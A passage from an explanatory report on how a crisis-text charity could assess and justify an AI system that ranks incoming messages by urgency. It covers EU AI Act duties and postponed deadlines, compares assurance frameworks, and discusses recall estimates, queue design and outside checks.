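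After launch, a deployer must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority. A death counts as a serious incident even if a malfunction led to it only indirectly, so the charity might have to report the death of a texter whose message the system had wrongly ranked low.

### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in the annex from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The EU said it postponed the dates because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems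 were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the charity launches its ranking before December 2027, it might never have to comply. But replacing the language model could count as a significant change, so the supplier's next major update might end the exemption.

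All deployers already have a duty to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. This is weaker than the original duty, which required them to ensure that staff knew enough. The European Union says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller enterprises. The current duty also covers people who operate the system on a deployer's behalf, so the charity still has to take such measures for its volunteers.

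| Framework | Status | Evidence that satisfies it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Voluntary, under revision | Documented risks, tests and responses | The organisation, or an assessor it chooses |
| ALTAI | Voluntary, dates from 2020 | Answers to a list of questions | The organisation's own team |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Technical documentation, tests against preset thresholds, rights assessment | Usually the provider before launch, then national authorities |
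| UK AI Playbook | Government guidance | The department's own assurance | The department |
| UK transparency records | Mandatory for central government | A published record | The department, then anyone who reads it |
| CLEAR Global's trust tools | Voluntary | Notes of conversations and of what changed | The facilitator |

### Evidence for the charity's four claims

The charity needs a result, but the frameworks often require a process instead. The second column below lists evidence that would support each claim, and the third gives the source of a requirement for that evidence or something close to it.

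| Claim | Evidence | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds urgent messages | Recall on messages that counsellors judged without seeing the score, with a pass mark set in advance | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15; "measure" in the NIST framework; ALTAI's questions on accuracy |
| It works across dialects | Recall and false positive rate for each dialect, given as ranges | AI Act, Articles 10 and 13; harmful bias in the NIST profile; ALTAI's questions on bias |
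| Counsellors catch its errors | Share of planted errors that counsellors correct, and how soon | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, Playbook Principle 4 and ALTAI all cover oversight, but none requires this measurement |
| People know and can object | A notice that texters understand, a way to opt out, and records of complaints and their results | AI Act, Articles 26 and 27; ALTAI's questions on communication and redress; UK transparency records; CLEAR Global's questions |

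The figures for dialects should be ranges because the charity will have only a few urgent messages in each minority dialect. The charity might also want to know texters' ethnicity to check for bias. The amended Act allows deployers to use such sensitive data for this purpose, but only if no other data would do, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but doesn't give them a right to refuse its use. ALTAI includes a question about the right to object, which comes from data protection law. The charity would also have to decide where in the queue to put someone who opts out. Placing them by order of arrival would be fairer than sending them to the back, and the charity could explain this in one sentence of the notice.

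### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence such as test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Test results alone don't include this argument. Engineers developed the method for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms, and England's health service requires an assurance case for clinical software. Neither the AI Act nor the other frameworks require one by that name.

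The author begins with a main claim and states its limits. The charity's main claim might be that ranking messages is acceptably safe on this text line, with its present staff and number of texters, compared with answering people in order of arrival. She divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support, and writes down the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Then she, or preferably somebody else, looks for ways a claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

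The main claim fails if any of the four smaller ones does. If the charity were 90% sure of each, and its doubts were unrelated, it would be only 66% sure of all four together.

Suppose the charity has tested its counsellors by planting 40 urgent messages with low scores in practice sessions, and they recognised 36 as urgent. This shows only that they recognise danger once they have opened a message. On a real shift, a low score puts the message at the bottom of the queue, so they open it last. The charity claims that counsellors catch errors, but it has no evidence that they will read such messages in time, and this is the weakest point in its case.

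The same gap undermines the claim that the system finds urgent messages. Suppose counsellors answered 9,000 of last month's 10,000 texters and judged 100 of them to be in urgent need, of whom 80 had scored in the top 3%. Recall appears to be 80%. But the other 1,000 texters gave up waiting, and nobody knows how many of them were in urgent need. Urgent texters with low scores are the most likely to be missing from the data in this way, because they wait longest. If 1% of the 1,000 were in urgent need and none of those had a high score, recall was 73%. If 3% were, it was 62%.

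Changing the queue would help more than better evidence would. Suppose 60 people are waiting on a Sunday night, and counsellors answer 40 an hour while another 40 arrive. If counsellors answered in order of arrival, a new texter would wait 90 minutes. Under strict ranking, newcomers would keep overtaking a woman whose message got the lowest score until the rush ended. If the charity moved only the top 3% forward and answered everyone else in order of arrival, she would wait two or three minutes longer than she would without the software. The system would still bring forward the same 80 urgent messages, and the charity would depend much less on counsellors finding the rest.

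Assurance cases can also become a formality. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A charity that writes its case after signing a contract will be tempted to make the same assumption about its own system. It could reduce the risk by asking an experienced counsellor, or another helpline, to look for flaws in the argument before the trustees decide.

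### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and AI, they conclude that the EU has too simple an idea of trust and oversells what the Act can achieve. They think people may still trust systems more or less than the systems deserve.

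The Act's wording partly supports them. Its stated purpose includes promoting "trustworthy" AI, but the test in Article 9 is whether the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement as part of its own risk management, and the article gives the people who bear the risks no say in it. If the charity is the provider, it could decide that missing one urgent message in five is acceptable. A texter might agree about the missed messages but object to a company's software reading her words at all. Crisis Text Line lost public trust because it shared texters' data, and more accurate ranking would not have prevented that.

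In the Act's defence, a regulator can check whether a provider has tested its system against a threshold more easily than whether the provider means well. A law that removes the most dangerous systems is useful even if nobody trusts the ones that remain. The rights assessment also covers matters beyond accuracy, such as complaints. These points support the duties but do little to justify the label, because a system can meet all the duties without earning anybody's trust. The charity could earn some of that trust by publishing its threshold and asking former texters about it before adopting it.

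### Checking one's own work

Most of the frameworks leave the checking to the organisation that wants to use the system. Even under the AI Act, providers assess their own compliance before launch, without an outside assessor, for most of the listed uses. A charity that has spent a year on a project has a reason to interpret its results favourably. It may also lack the knowledge to recognise problems with the system, as the Tessa case showed.

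Self-assessment under the Act carries more weight than a voluntary checklist because an authority can demand the documents later and act on what it finds. Outside checks aren't always better than self-assessment, as Ontario's approval of error-prone medical scribes showed, and an outside auditor may know little about crisis work.

But these points don't justify skipping outside checks entirely. The charity could get much of the benefit by having an outsider test only its weakest claim. For example, two helplines could plant urgent messages in each other's practice sessions and measure how long counsellors take to reach them. This would take a few days of staff time.

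### What small organisations can afford

The NIST framework has 72 subcategories, by the unofficial summary's count. If each took half a day, a charity would need 36 working days to go through them before it tested anything. The amended AI Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises supply simplified technical documentation, but a charity might not qualify because the EU's definition of an enterprise depends on economic activity.

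Some evidence takes too long to collect, even for a charity with money. To estimate recall to within ten percentage points, the charity needs about 60 urgent messages. If 1% of messages are urgent, it has to collect about 6,000 messages to find them. For a dialect with 500 messages a month, that would take a year, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

Supporters of the frameworks can reply that they allow proportionate effort. The NIST framework is voluntary, ALTAI lets organisations choose the questions that fit their system, and Article 14 ties oversight to the level of risk. Charities can also share the work. Four helplines with similar traffic could collect those 6,000 messages in three months, and a supplier could test a product once for all its customers.

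The amount of evidence a charity needs before using a system should depend on how much harm an error can do. A stricter view is that a charity shouldn't use a system if it can't afford to find out whom the system misses. This is persuasive for strict ranking, where a missed texter may wait for hours. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because answering in order of arrival also leaves people in danger waiting, and nobody asks a charity to prove that its old queue is safe. If the charity moves only the texters with the highest scores forward, an error delays a texter by a few minutes, so the charity can reasonably start with less evidence than for strict ranking.
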